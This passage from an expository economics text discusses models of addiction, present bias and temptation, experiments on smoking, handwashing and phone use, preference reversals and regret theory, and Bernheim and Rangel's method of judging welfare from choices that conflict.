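### Changes that people know are coming

Gruber and Köszegi's own test avoids that difficulty. They found 68 state tax changes that took effect at least a month after the legislature passed them, so smokers had a chance to hear about them beforehand.

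Sales data couldn't be used for this test because people stock up before a tax rise. In November 1988, California announced that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell back to around 6. So Gruber and Köszegi used birth certificates, which in nearly every state had included the mother's smoking since 1989. With about 4 million births a year, they could measure smoking month by month. They found that mothers smoked less after a tax rise was passed but before it took effect, and estimated that a coming 10% price rise cut smoking by about 1.8% in that period.

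This is better evidence than annual sales, and the result held up when Gruber and Köszegi allowed for state trends. But women who still smoke when they give birth may differ from other smokers, and the estimate is only a little over twice its standard error. They also worried that publicity about the tax might make women less willing to admit to smoking, but found no extra anti-smoking advertising in Boston newspapers before two Massachusetts tax rises.

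For *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction*, Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2017) gave households in West Bengal soap dispensers with hidden sensors. They told some households, chosen by lottery, that in two months they would start to receive reports on their daily handwashing. These households washed 39% more than others that were not expecting reports, and the gap grew as the date approached. People would behave this way if they knew that practice makes washing easier and wanted to have the habit by the time the reports began.

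Other households learned that their rewards for washing would triple but did not prepare at all. Hussam and colleagues point out that tripling the rewards raised washing by only 8%, so there was little to prepare for. That is reasonable, but then this half of the experiment could hardly have counted against the theory. The habit was also fairly weak. According to the Science News article *Small bribes may help people build healthy handwashing habits*, soap use dropped abruptly when rewards and reports stopped, though nine months later the households that had earned rewards still washed 16 percentage points more than those that had only received a dispenser.

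Phone use is more like smoking than soap use is. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour those participants cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, so part of the use was habit.

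Participants predicted this persistence accurately, and they knew about the payments three weeks in advance. Someone who took the habit into account would have started cutting down straight away, because using the phone less now makes it easier to cut down later, when each hour cut earns money. Participants hardly did so. Their early response was about 12% of what Allcott and colleagues' model predicts for fully forward-looking people, and it may have been zero. They knew about the habit but mostly ignored it when they picked up the phone, which economists class as projection bias. Allcott and colleagues note that earlier studies that ruled out complete myopia could have missed a great deal of this bias.

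### Planning ahead and still smoking too much

Even perfect foresight wouldn't show that a smoker chooses well. Gruber and Köszegi kept the smoker from Becker and Murphy's model and changed only the way she discounts. At time t she tries to make this sum as large as possible:

U(t) + β[δU(t+1) + δ²U(t+2) + …]

U is her utility in each period. The factor δ is ordinary patience, the weight she gives to any period relative to the one before it. (In Becker and Murphy's equations, the same letter stood for the rate at which the stock wears off.) The factor β is an extra discount on all future periods, and it produces present bias when it is below 1. When β equals 1, she discounts the future in the same way as Becker and Murphy's smoker.

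Suppose Monday's cigarette gives 10 units of pleasure that day and does 12 units of harm on Tuesday. Here is what it is worth to three women when they think about it on Sunday and when they have it in hand on Monday.

| | Value on Sunday | Value on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Patient (β = 1, δ = 1) | −2 | −2 |
| Impatient but consistent (β = 1, δ = 0.7) | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Present-biased (β = 0.7, δ = 1) | −1.4 | +1.6 |

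Both women smoke on Monday, but only the impatient one planned to. The present-biased woman planned on Sunday not to smoke, because she then discounted the pleasure and the harm equally. On Monday she discounts only the harm, so she smokes. An observer who saw the women only on Monday couldn't tell them apart.

Economists call present-biased people sophisticated if they know that they will break their plans. In Gruber and Köszegi's model, a sophisticated smoker treats her future selves almost as other people, whose behaviour she has to predict and can try to influence. A naive smoker wrongly believes that she will stop when she plans to. Both kinds of smoker cut back when they hear of a coming tax, as long as the good is addictive enough, for much the same reason as Becker and Murphy's smoker. They expect to smoke less once the tax starts, so there is less point in building up a craving now.

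So the fall in smoking among new mothers fits either theory. In principle, economists could separate the two by comparing how smokers respond to price changes one month away and two months away. Gruber and Köszegi tried, but even when they pooled all the waiting months, their estimate was only 2.3 times its standard error, too imprecise to split by month. Dragone and Raggi concede that their equation can't tell the two theories apart either.

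This strengthens Ole Røgeberg's criticism that rational addiction is a poor basis for judging welfare. The price tests could have shown that smokers were myopic, which would have contradicted the theory. They could not have shown whether smokers choose well, because a woman who regrets every pack could still respond to prices as the theory predicts.

### Thirty dollars a pack

Even if the theories predict the same behaviour, which one is right matters for taxes because of how much harm smokers do to themselves. Gruber and Köszegi counted only early death, leaving out coughing and illness. They valued a worker's life at $6.4 million, which at a discount rate of 4% made an extra year at the end of a smoker's life worth $99,110. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average, so the loss came to $30.45 a pack, roughly 100 times the usual estimates of the harm to other people. In a later essay, Gruber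 gave the figure as $35.

A smoker with no present bias already weighs that $30.45 of harm per pack when she buys, so it gives no reason for a tax. Gruber and Köszegi assumed a β of 0.9 over a month, which means the smoker neglects a tenth of the harm, or about $3.05 a pack. The best tax is lower, because a sophisticated smoker already smokes a little less today to restrain herself tomorrow. Their formula gave taxes from 33 cents to $2.89, depending on how fast the habit fades and how strongly past smoking drives present smoking. The lowest taxes would require a strong habit that fades slowly, but after real tax increases, smoking settled at its new level too quickly to fit that assumption. They therefore put the minimum at about a dollar, when state and federal taxes together averaged 65 cents.

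The dollar figure depends heavily on β, which Gruber and Köszegi took from laboratory evidence because they could not estimate it from smoking. They chose 0.9 as a modest figure, since most of that evidence implies stronger present bias. In one of their middling cases, where 60% of the stock wears off each month, the tax is $1.70 at a β of 0.9 but only 16 cents at 0.99. So the size of the tax depends on how well the results of experiments with small rewards apply to cigarettes.

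Present bias also changes who gains from the tax. Gruber and Koszegi (2002), in *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads*, report that the poorest quarter of Americans spent 3.2% of their income on cigarettes and the richest quarter 0.4%. So if smoking is a taste, a cigarette tax falls hardest on the poor. But poorer smokers also cut back more when prices rise. If they are smoking more than they want to, the tax helps them more than it helps richer smokers, and for most of the values Gruber and Koszegi tried, this extra benefit made the tax progressive.

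### Looking for self-control problems directly

Prices can't separate the theories, but other behaviour might. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish quitting aids, which make it less unpleasant not to smoke, from self-control devices, which make smoking itself less attractive. Becker and Murphy's smoker might buy an aid, but she has no use for a device, because she gains nothing by spoiling an option she won't choose. Yet people in one quitting programme tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. This favours present bias over rational addiction, although a person with steady tastes who dislikes being tempted might do the same, as Bernheim's list of explanations showed.

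Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, the forecasts did not predict who would quit. Of those who expected to have stopped, 74% were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue. These teenagers made an error, whether they were naive about their self-control or did not know how addictive cigarettes are.

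Adult smokers try to quit about once every eight and a half months, and 54% of serious attempts fail within a week. Becker and Murphy interpret these failures as smokers searching for the right method. Gruber and Köszegi reply that smokers would have to be implausibly slow learners for this to be true.

A different approach is to ask people how they feel. Gruber and Mullainathan (2002) did this in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* and found that likely smokers were happier after cigarette taxes rose. They compared these people with everyone else, which removes the effect of anything that makes a whole state happier at the time of a tax rise. Other excise taxes had no such effect, which makes coincidence less likely. The Canadian data covered 100,663 respondents between 1985 and 1998, according to *Gruber & Mullainathan (2006)*, an entry in the World Database of Happiness. But the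 finding may not be general. In American survey data from 2005 to 2010, smokers' life satisfaction did not change relative to that of non-smokers when cigarette taxes rose.

The phone experiment gives the most direct evidence, because participants could choose their own restrictions. Allcott and colleagues gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override it immediately. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits to the end. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. They kept their limits for months, which makes it a less convincing explanation that they were trying to please the researchers, as people sometimes do when they accept such devices.

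To estimate the full effect of self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues put these results into a model with habits, in which less use today means less craving tomorrow, so the effect builds up over time. They estimated that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a 31% reduction. The effect varies widely from person to person. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

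The 2026 paper estimates the loss from overuse at $4.62 a person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. That is small compared with the $50 billion to $300 billion a year that a single platform may be worth to its users, so most people could be using social media too much and still be better off with it than without it. One limitation of the experiment is that participants volunteered through social media advertisements. Another is that the surveys walked them through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective. Those with the tool said they were less likely to use their phones for longer than they intended, but the changes in their happiness and life satisfaction were too small to distinguish from zero.

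### Cravings that bypass the plan

Errors other than present bias could also produce addiction. A present-biased smoker still compares the benefits and harms of each cigarette, though she gives too little weight to those in the future. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, suggested that an addict sometimes uses a drug without making any such comparison. In their model, a cue, such as the bar where she used to smoke, can put her into a "hot" mode in which she uses the drug whatever her preferences are. The more she has used it, the more easily cues trigger this mode.

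They base this on research suggesting that addictive drugs disrupt the way the brain forecasts pleasure, so that a person can want a drug intensely without liking it much. The rest of the time she chooses sensibly. She knows she is vulnerable and manages it, for example by drinking somewhere else. So she too plans ahead, and may well respond to news of a higher price.

In Bernheim and Rangel's model, an addict makes mistakes only when a cue puts her in a hot state, so an economist can judge her welfare by counting only the choices she makes in a cool state. This method is only as good as the evidence that hot states exist and that an observer can recognise them. The model also changes the case for a cigarette tax. A higher price helps a present-biased smoker because she weighs it when she decides. If a cue makes someone smoke whatever the price, the tax costs her money at that moment without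 stopping her. Banning cigarette displays, which would remove a cue, might help her more.

### Whose plan should the tax serve?

To say that a present-biased smoker smokes too much, an economist has to favor what she wants on Sunday for the next day over what she wants when Monday comes. Gruber and Köszegi did this by judging her welfare with β set to 1, which removes the extra weight she gives the present. They argued that she would use these preferences if she voted today on a tax that started tomorrow.

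Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, objects that this makes the earliest self a dictator over all the later ones. That seems harmless when Sunday's self is sober and Monday's is craving a cigarette. But someone might also commit to climbing Everest without oxygen next year so he can boast at a party tonight, and few people would want the government to hold him to it. Rasmusen notes that Caplin and Leahy, and separately Whitman, had already criticised economists for favouring the earliest self.

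Gruber and Köszegi's partial answer is that a small tax makes every one of the smoker's selves better off by her own standards. The present-biased woman in the table shows why. Suppose she would otherwise smoke on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and a ban stops her on all three days. Monday's self loses a cigarette worth 1.6 to her. But from her point of view each of the two later cigarettes does more harm than good, and avoiding them is worth 1.4 apiece, so she gains 1.2 overall. Tuesday's and Wednesday's selves gain much more, because they also escape the harm from the day before. All three selves benefit, so no self's preferences have to override the others'. The argument fails if only one cigarette is at stake, and it doesn't settle how large a tax should be. Gruber and Köszegi acknowledge that their tax would be somewhat lower if they let the self who is alive when the tax begins keep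 her own present bias.

Rasmusen also shows that the case for intervention may not depend on present bias. Suppose a person's future self would pay $20,000 to prevent a vice that is worth only $5,000 to the present self. If we treat the two selves as separate people, as economists do with a factory and its neighbours, the vice does more harm than good and there is a case for banning it. This holds even if the person discounts consistently, as long as she can't borrow against her future income. By the same reasoning, the government could also restrict Becker and Murphy's rational addict.

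Rasmusen describes a gentler policy that Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla proposed. A smoker could buy a licence that would make her pay high cigarette taxes in future. In return, her future self would receive a lump sum large enough to leave it better off overall. Smokers who are happy with their habit would not have to buy one.

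## What would show that a choice is an error?

Someone who gives two conflicting answers to the same question seems to have made a mistake at least once. Psychologists found a famous conflict of this kind in 1971, and economists have since explained it both as an error and as a taste. Economists need evidence or assumptions from outside the choices to decide between such explanations, and they disagree about whether economics should use that kind of evidence or assumption.

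### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets were worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

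In the standard model, the lowest price a person will accept for a bet is the sum of money she likes exactly as much as the bet. So the bet she prefers should also have the higher price. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. Economists call this preference reversal. When the students chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only 6% of the time. Carelessness alone would have produced these two conflicts between choice and price about equally often.

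Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people use one method to price a bet and another to choose between bets. Someone who sets a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. Someone who chooses between two bets has no such starting point and can compare odds with odds and losses with losses. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more often people priced the long shot higher, but the relative size of the prize had no effect on which bet they chose. Possible losses affected which bet they chose but not the prices they set.

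In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money. They answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. They still reversed in 56% of the cases where they chose the safe bet.

Afterwards the experimenters tried to talk eleven of these students out of their answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded one student who had chosen the safe bet three times, but whose final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would then have neither bet and 150 fewer points, and the trader could start again. Of the eleven students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three changed only after hearing about this "money pump". The other two refused, insisting that their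 answers reflected how they really felt.

The nine changes of mind suggest error, but the interviewers pressed harder when students resisted, so some may simply have given in. Lichtenstein and Slovic did not call the behaviour irrational. A rough method of pricing saves effort, and outside a laboratory there is rarely a trader to exploit it.

Economists were suspicious of the result. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They suspected, among other things, that people don't think hard about imaginary money. But reversals followed 56% of choices of the safe bet when the money was imaginary, and 70% when it was real. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas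 casino.

### Regret as a taste

In the early 1980s, the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden showed that a person could reverse in this way without making an error. In their regret theory, people care about what they get and what they would have got from the option they turned down. Doubling the difference between the two more than doubles how much it matters.

Suppose someone draws a ticket that is equally likely to be red, white or blue, and a woman can have one of these options:

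| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $18 | $0 | $0 |
| Safe bet | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Cash | $6 | $6 | $6 |

Suppose also that her regret grows with the square of the difference, so that missing out on $10 feels four times as bad as missing out on $5. If the ticket is white, the safe bet puts her $10 ahead of the long shot, which counts as 100. If it is red, the safe bet leaves her $8 behind, which counts as 64, so she chooses the safe bet.

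The long shot is $12 ahead of the cash on red, which counts as 144, and $6 behind on both white and blue, which counts as 72 in total. So she will not sell the long shot for $6. But she will sell the safe bet for $6, because the cash is $6 ahead on blue, which counts as 36, and $4 behind on each of the other colours, which counts as 32 in total. The lowest prices she would accept are $7.46 for the long shot and $5.86 for the safe bet. She has reversed just as the students did, even though she did what she wanted every time.

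Her preferences go in a circle, from the safe bet to the long shot to the cash and back. No utility function that ranks only the bets and the cash can describe these preferences. As Braga (2003) explains in *Preference Reversal*, the reversals seem to require economists to give up either the assumption that preferences don't go in circles or the assumption that people want the same thing however they are asked. Regret theory keeps the second assumption.

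If regret explains the reversals, people should also go in circles when they only make choices and never name a price. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman ran a test of this kind in 1990. They attributed only about a tenth of reversals to circular preferences and most to overpricing of the long shot. People would price the bet above some sum of money, then choose that sum over the bet. Regret may still influence choices, but it can't be the main reason for the reversals. Collins and James (2015) explained them by a combination of the way people respond and random noise in their choices.

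### Temptation as a taste

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied the same strategy to self-control. Models of present bias explain why people restrict their own options by assuming that their preferences change when the time comes to choose. Gul and Pesendorfer's 2001 paper, *Temptation and Self-Control*, instead keeps preferences fixed and allows people to care about which options they have as well as which one they choose.

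In their example, a woman decides in the morning where to have lunch. She values a menu A at

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y can be any dish on the menu. The function u is how much she values a dish if it is the only one available, and v is how tempting it is. At lunchtime she picks the dish with the highest u + v. If she resists the most tempting dish, she pays a cost of self-control, which is the difference in v between that dish and the one she eats.

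Suppose the vegetarian dish has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and the hamburger has a u of 4 and a v of 4. A vegetarian restaurant is worth 10 to her, and a burger bar is worth 4. At a restaurant that serves both, she orders the vegetarian dish, because its u and v add up to 10 and the hamburger's add up to 8. But resisting the hamburger lowers the value of that menu by 4, to 6, so she would pay to have the hamburger taken off the menu even though she knows she wouldn't order it. If she is hungrier and the hamburger's v rises to 8, its total rises to 12 and she orders it. The menu is then worth 4, the same as a burger bar.

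A woman with present bias would pay to remove the hamburger only if she expected to order it. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, used this difference to test the theories. Participants did a dull task for pay and could be tempted to give up some of the money to read a strange personal story from someone else in the room. Between 23% and 36% ranked having no access to the story first, having the choice second, and getting the story for certain last. Almost all of them predicted that they would resist, and only one read the story when faced with the choice. Only 2.5% of participants ranked the options as a standard model of present bias predicts.

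This is good evidence that resisting temptation can be unpleasant in itself, at least when the temptation is gossip. It doesn't rule out present bias for cigarettes. Behaviour that favours present bias over temptation preferences would also be hard to find. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) report that in finite settings their temptation model covers all the behaviour that present-bias models generate. One way it can do this is by making self-control so unpleasant that the person always gives in.

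### A tax that stops her smoking and makes her worse off

In *Harmful Addiction* (2005), Gul and Pesendorfer extended the model to drugs. They call drug use compulsive if the person would have chosen differently had she been able to commit in advance, and they call a drug addictive if taking it makes her more compulsive later. In the formula, past use multiplies v, so each dose makes the next one harder to resist.

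Their conclusions about policy differ sharply from those of Gruber and Köszegi. Suppose that on a given day, not smoking has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and smoking has a u of 4 and a v of 8. A tax lowers the u of smoking by 3. A ban removes smoking from the menu.

| | What she does | Her welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | Smokes (12 beats 10) | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| Tax | Abstains (10 beats 9) | 10 − 8 = 2 |
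| Ban | Abstains | 10 |

The tax stops her smoking but makes her worse off, because the cigarettes are still in the shop and she now spends the day resisting them. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that in their model a tax that only changes the price always reduces welfare, while a ban can raise it. If she had present bias instead, with no cost of self-control, the same tax would raise her welfare from 4 to 10. She stops smoking in both cases, so we can't tell from sales figures whether the tax helped her.

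Gul and Pesendorfer looked for other evidence in an opinion poll. Their model predicts that smokers will vote against a cigarette tax, whereas Gruber and Köszegi's predicts they will vote for one. In 2002, 66% of smokers in Connecticut opposed a tax rise of 61 cents a pack and 32% supported it. That counts against Gruber and Köszegi's prediction, but Becker and Murphy would also expect smokers who are happy with their habit to oppose the tax.

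They also questioned the finding that likely smokers report being happier after a tax rise. Suppose a government made everyone have a painful operation with a small, lasting benefit. A survey some time later would find people happier, because the pain would be over but the benefit would remain. This is a fair point about the misery of withdrawal, but it applies less well to the tax itself, since anyone who still smokes pays it with every pack.

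### Does economics need a notion of error?

Gul and Pesendorfer write that the welfare measure in *Harmful Addiction* "refuses to second-guess the decisions of individuals". By this measure, a smoker who would commit herself to quitting is better off committed, but if she can't commit herself and smokes, smoking is the best she can do. Policies that help people commit themselves can therefore improve welfare in the model, even though no choice in it counts as an error.

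Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended this as the right approach for economics generally. They argued that economics and psychology ask different questions. Economic models describe only choices, so evidence about the brain can't refute them. Gul and Pesendorfer accepted that psychology can be useful to economists, as Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) points out. But they saw no use in economics for a supposed true preference that never shows up in anything a person would choose. On this view, calling a choice an error amounts to giving advice, which is a therapist's job.

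In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer replied that the essay makes two arguments. One defines economics as the study of choice data, and he saw no point in debating a definition. The other is that economists can already describe any anomaly in terms of preferences, beliefs and constraints. Camerer largely agreed, but thought these descriptions eventually become so clumsy that borrowing the psychologists' terms is easier.

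Camerer also disputed Gul and Pesendorfer's claim that their opponents had no example of measuring something like a person's attitude to risk through brain imaging. He cited an experiment on ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets with unknown odds. The less people disliked such bets, the less activity they had in one region at the front of the brain. The experimenters extended this trend to zero activity to predict that patients with damage to the region would score 0.85 on their measure. The patients' choices gave a score of 0.82.

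Brain data can help predict choices, but that doesn't show that ambiguity aversion is an error, since a taste would also have some basis in the brain.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has a more basic objection. People choose on the basis of what they believe as well as what they want, so nobody can infer a preference from a choice without some idea of what the person believed. Bernheim's Norma, for example, took a box of pears because she thought it held bananas. Bryan Caplan argued at Econlib (2006) that because economics and psychology both study people's beliefs, a finding in one can contradict a theory in the other.

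To predict that Norma would swap boxes as soon as she looked inside, an economist needs to know what she believes is in the box. This counts against a reply that Gul and Pesendorfer could make, that beliefs are just part of a model that fits choices. Schipper (2009) argues in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because its theories contain things that no choice could reveal.

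### Bets that reveal a false belief

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Botond Köszegi and Matthew Rabin try to bring errors into economics while still relying mainly on choices. They begin with a more extreme version of Bernheim's example of the man who splits a prize out of guilt. A man who always picks cake over a painful death might dislike the death only when he has a choice, and be happiest if somebody imposed it on him. Economists reject this story because it is absurd, although no choice could refute it.

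The same problem affects temptation preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer infer what the woman wants for lunch from her choice of restaurant in the morning. This works only if the hamburger doesn't already influence her when she chooses the restaurant, which is a plausible assumption.

Since every theory needs assumptions like these, Köszegi and Rabin propose choosing reasonable ones that reveal errors as well as tastes. They make a modest assumption about tastes, use bets to find out what a person believes, and compare those beliefs with the facts. If the beliefs are false, they look for a theory of the error that also explains the person's behaviour elsewhere.

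In their main example, someone who has watched a fair coin land heads six times in a row bets on the next toss. A correct bet on heads gives her a 55% chance of winning $1, and a correct bet on tails gives her a 45% chance. Because the coin is fair, her overall chance of winning is 27.5% if she bets on heads and 22.5% if she bets on tails. If she bets on tails, and she wants the dollar equally however the coin lands, she must think the chance of tails is at least 55%. That would be the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads.

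Once Köszegi and Rabin know about the error, they can work out her tastes. They compare two people, Giles and Fiona. After six heads, suppose each can choose between these:

- $10 if the next toss is heads and $20 if it is tails
- $21 if it is heads and $10 if it is tails

Giles takes the second option, which is worth 50 cents more on average, and Fiona takes the first. An economist who assumes that Fiona understands coins will struggle to explain her tastes, since she sometimes seems to prefer less money. But she has the same tastes as Giles and wrongly thinks that tails has a 55% chance. Given that belief, her choices fit exactly the same utility function as his, in which the value of money rises with its square root.

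This example depends on her knowing that the coin is fair. *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers someone who doesn't know whether a process is steady, tends to repeat itself or tends to switch. After seeing some results, she may reasonably think the process is more likely to switch than to repeat, and bet against a streak. So an economist can't call her belief an error without knowing what she knew about the process.

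Köszegi and Rabin also apply the method to people's beliefs about themselves. Suppose a man often bets a small sum that he will exercise that night, and every time he watches television instead. He seems to overestimate his self-control. If he won the bet one night in four, though, making it might be sensible, because it would give him a reason to exercise. Köszegi and Rabin admit that they found no way to measure his beliefs in that case.

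### What another taste costs

Economists can refute particular theories that explain anomalies by tastes. Regret theory predicted circular choices, but these were too rare to explain most reversals. Gul and Pesendorfer's model also rules out some choices, because it assumes that if a person prefers one menu to another, a menu combining the two will rank somewhere between them. It can't describe a woman who prefers a burger bar to a restaurant that serves both hamburgers and vegetables, because ordering a hamburger makes her feel guilty only when she could have had the vegetables. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the assumption excludes plausible kinds of temptation.

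Nobody can refute the general claim that some taste explains a choice. If regret doesn't explain it, an economist can propose a taste for high prices, and if guilt doesn't fit the choices from one menu, the economist can assume that guilt varies from menu to menu. Each addition lets the theory fit more behaviour, so it predicts less.

Assuming that a diner has a single ranking of dishes rules out most patterns of choice, but letting her tastes depend on the menu in any way at all rules out none. With three dishes, a restaurant can offer four different menus of two or more dishes, and a diner can pick one dish from each menu in 24 ways. Only six of these fit a single ranking. With four dishes there are 20,736 ways, and only 24 fit. Stigler and Becker complained that changing tastes gave theorists too much freedom, and tastes that depend on the menu can give them just as much.

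An added taste can also make other choices uninformative. Suppose that after six heads, Fiona asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. If she thinks tails is due, her request shows that she likes blueberries more. If she enjoys betting on a change, as in a taste account of her coin bets, an economist can't tell from her request which berry she prefers. The error account is better here because it explains the coin bets and also lets an economist infer which berry she prefers.

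But an economist who can posit a new mistake for every puzzle can no more be proved wrong than one who can posit a new taste. Köszegi and Rabin accept this and ask for theories of error that have few free parameters and apply in many settings. They also point out that when mistakes are hard to observe, assuming that people make none is a strong assumption too.

Their example is small investors who trade so often that fees use up much of their returns. These investors may enjoy trading, or they may overestimate the shares they buy. If they would also bet that those shares will beat the market, overestimation becomes the more likely explanation. A theorist could still say that they enjoy making that bet too.

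### Four kinds of evidence, and how to explain each by a taste

Economists offer several kinds of evidence that a choice is an error, and each one leaves room for a taste:

- **A false belief.** A person's bets may show that she is wrong about the facts. But she may instead value money more in some circumstances than in others. An investor who owns shares is poorer when the market falls and needs a dollar more, so she may bet on a fall without expecting one.
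- **A later change of mind.** In another of Köszegi and Rabin's examples, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would commit herself to that if she could, but asks for it during labour. Her prediction was wrong. That doesn't show which choice was the error, because she may have failed to imagine the pain or failed to keep to a plan she still believed in. On a taste account, her wants changed when the pain began and both choices were right at the time.
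- **A response to something irrelevant.** Camerer reports that people ate less beef when news outlets called a cattle disease "mad cow disease" instead of using its scientific name. The meat was the same. But if the name makes a steak less pleasant to eat, it has changed what the diner gets, and avoiding beef can be a taste.
- **A demand for commitment.** Someone who pays to remove an option seems to expect to misuse it. She may instead expect to resist it and find resisting unpleasant, like most of the people in Toussaert's experiment who wanted no access to the story.

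## Can welfare be judged from choices that conflict?

Economists often can't settle whether a choice expresses a taste or an error, but governments still want to know whether a policy makes people better off. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a way to judge this without resolving that dispute. They rank one option above another when a person's choices consistently favor it, and leave the two unranked when the choices conflict.

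Many economists defer to choices because they think choices show what a person really wants. Bernheim and Rangel start from a different reading of revealed preference, which defines welfare by choice, so that "better for a person" means roughly "what she would choose". Utility functions can still help predict her behaviour, but they play no direct part in judging her welfare. Bernheim gives three possible reasons for deferring to choice: choices may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of respecting them may lead to better government, or they may simply deserve respect.

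The man who always splits a prize out of guilt might be happiest if somebody gave him all of it. Under this definition, Bernheim and Rangel don't need to find out whether that is true, but if it is, their method will miss it.

### Menus and frames

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation by a menu X and a frame d, which they call an "ancillary condition". The menu lists what the person could have, given the information available to her. The frame is any other feature of the situation that may affect her choice but that an official choosing on her behalf would ignore, such as when she decides or the order in which the options are listed.

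An economist could treat almost any feature of the frame as part of the options on the menu, so that "cake ordered on Monday" and "cake ordered on Tuesday" count as different dishes. This would remove every conflict, but each option would then appear in only one situation, and the economist could learn nothing about one choice from another.

To decide whether a feature is part of the option or a frame, Bernheim and Rangel ask what would happen if an official made the choice instead. A red car is still red if the official picks it, so colour is part of the option. But if the option is "cake that I chose at lunchtime", the official can't give it to the woman, and her own choices wouldn't help the official decide. So Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of choice as a frame.

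Dalton and Ghosal (2010), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, object that frames matter for welfare, even though a person can't change them at the moment she chooses. Bernheim and Rangel had allowed for this kind of disagreement. Economists who draw the line between option and frame differently can use the same method and trace any difference in their conclusions to where they drew the line.

### Fruit, cake or nothing

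Suppose a woman can order a dessert either a day ahead or on the spot. Here is what she picks from each menu.

| Menu | A day ahead | On the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit, cake | Fruit | Cake |
| Fruit, nothing | Fruit | Fruit |
| Cake, nothing | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit, cake, nothing | Fruit | Cake |

Bernheim and Rangel rank options by the unambiguous choice relation, P*. Option x ranks above option y (x P* y) if a person never picks y when x is available, in any frame.

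Four situations in the table offer both fruit and no dessert, and she never chooses no dessert. So fruit ranks above no dessert, and by the same reasoning so does cake. Four situations offer both fruit and cake. She picks fruit in two and cake in the other two, so neither ranks above the other. If she has no dessert, giving her either one makes her better off. If she has cake, replacing it with fruit is neither an improvement nor a loss.

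This doesn't mean she is indifferent between the fruit and the cake. If she were, a slightly bigger slice would be enough to put cake ahead. But even with the bigger slice, she might still order fruit a day ahead and cake on the spot, which would leave the two unranked.

When frames make no difference and a person's choices obey the standard axioms, P* is the same as ordinary revealed preference. If her choices depend on the situation, an option can count as one of the best on a menu under P* even though she never picks it from that menu. Bernheim and Rangel give an example based loosely on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper. A shopper takes strawberry jam whenever the shop has only one other flavour, but buys nothing when it has thirty. Her choice from the full shelf suggests that buying nothing is best for her, but her choices from the short menus suggest that strawberry jam is best and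 that the full shelf overwhelmed her. P* does not rank strawberry jam against buying nothing, so either could be her best option.

### Why P* never goes in a circle

A ranking that goes in a circle is useless for judging welfare, because every option in the circle has another ranked above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never goes in a circle, however erratic a person's choices are.

Suppose P* ranked fruit above cake, cake above ice cream and ice cream above fruit, and the woman were offered all three. She couldn't pick cake, because fruit is on the menu. She couldn't pick ice cream, because cake is there, or fruit, because ice cream is there. But she has to pick one of the three, so P* can't rank them in a circle. (If she could leave without a dessert, that would be a different menu, with "nothing" as a fourth option.) The same argument rules out longer circles.

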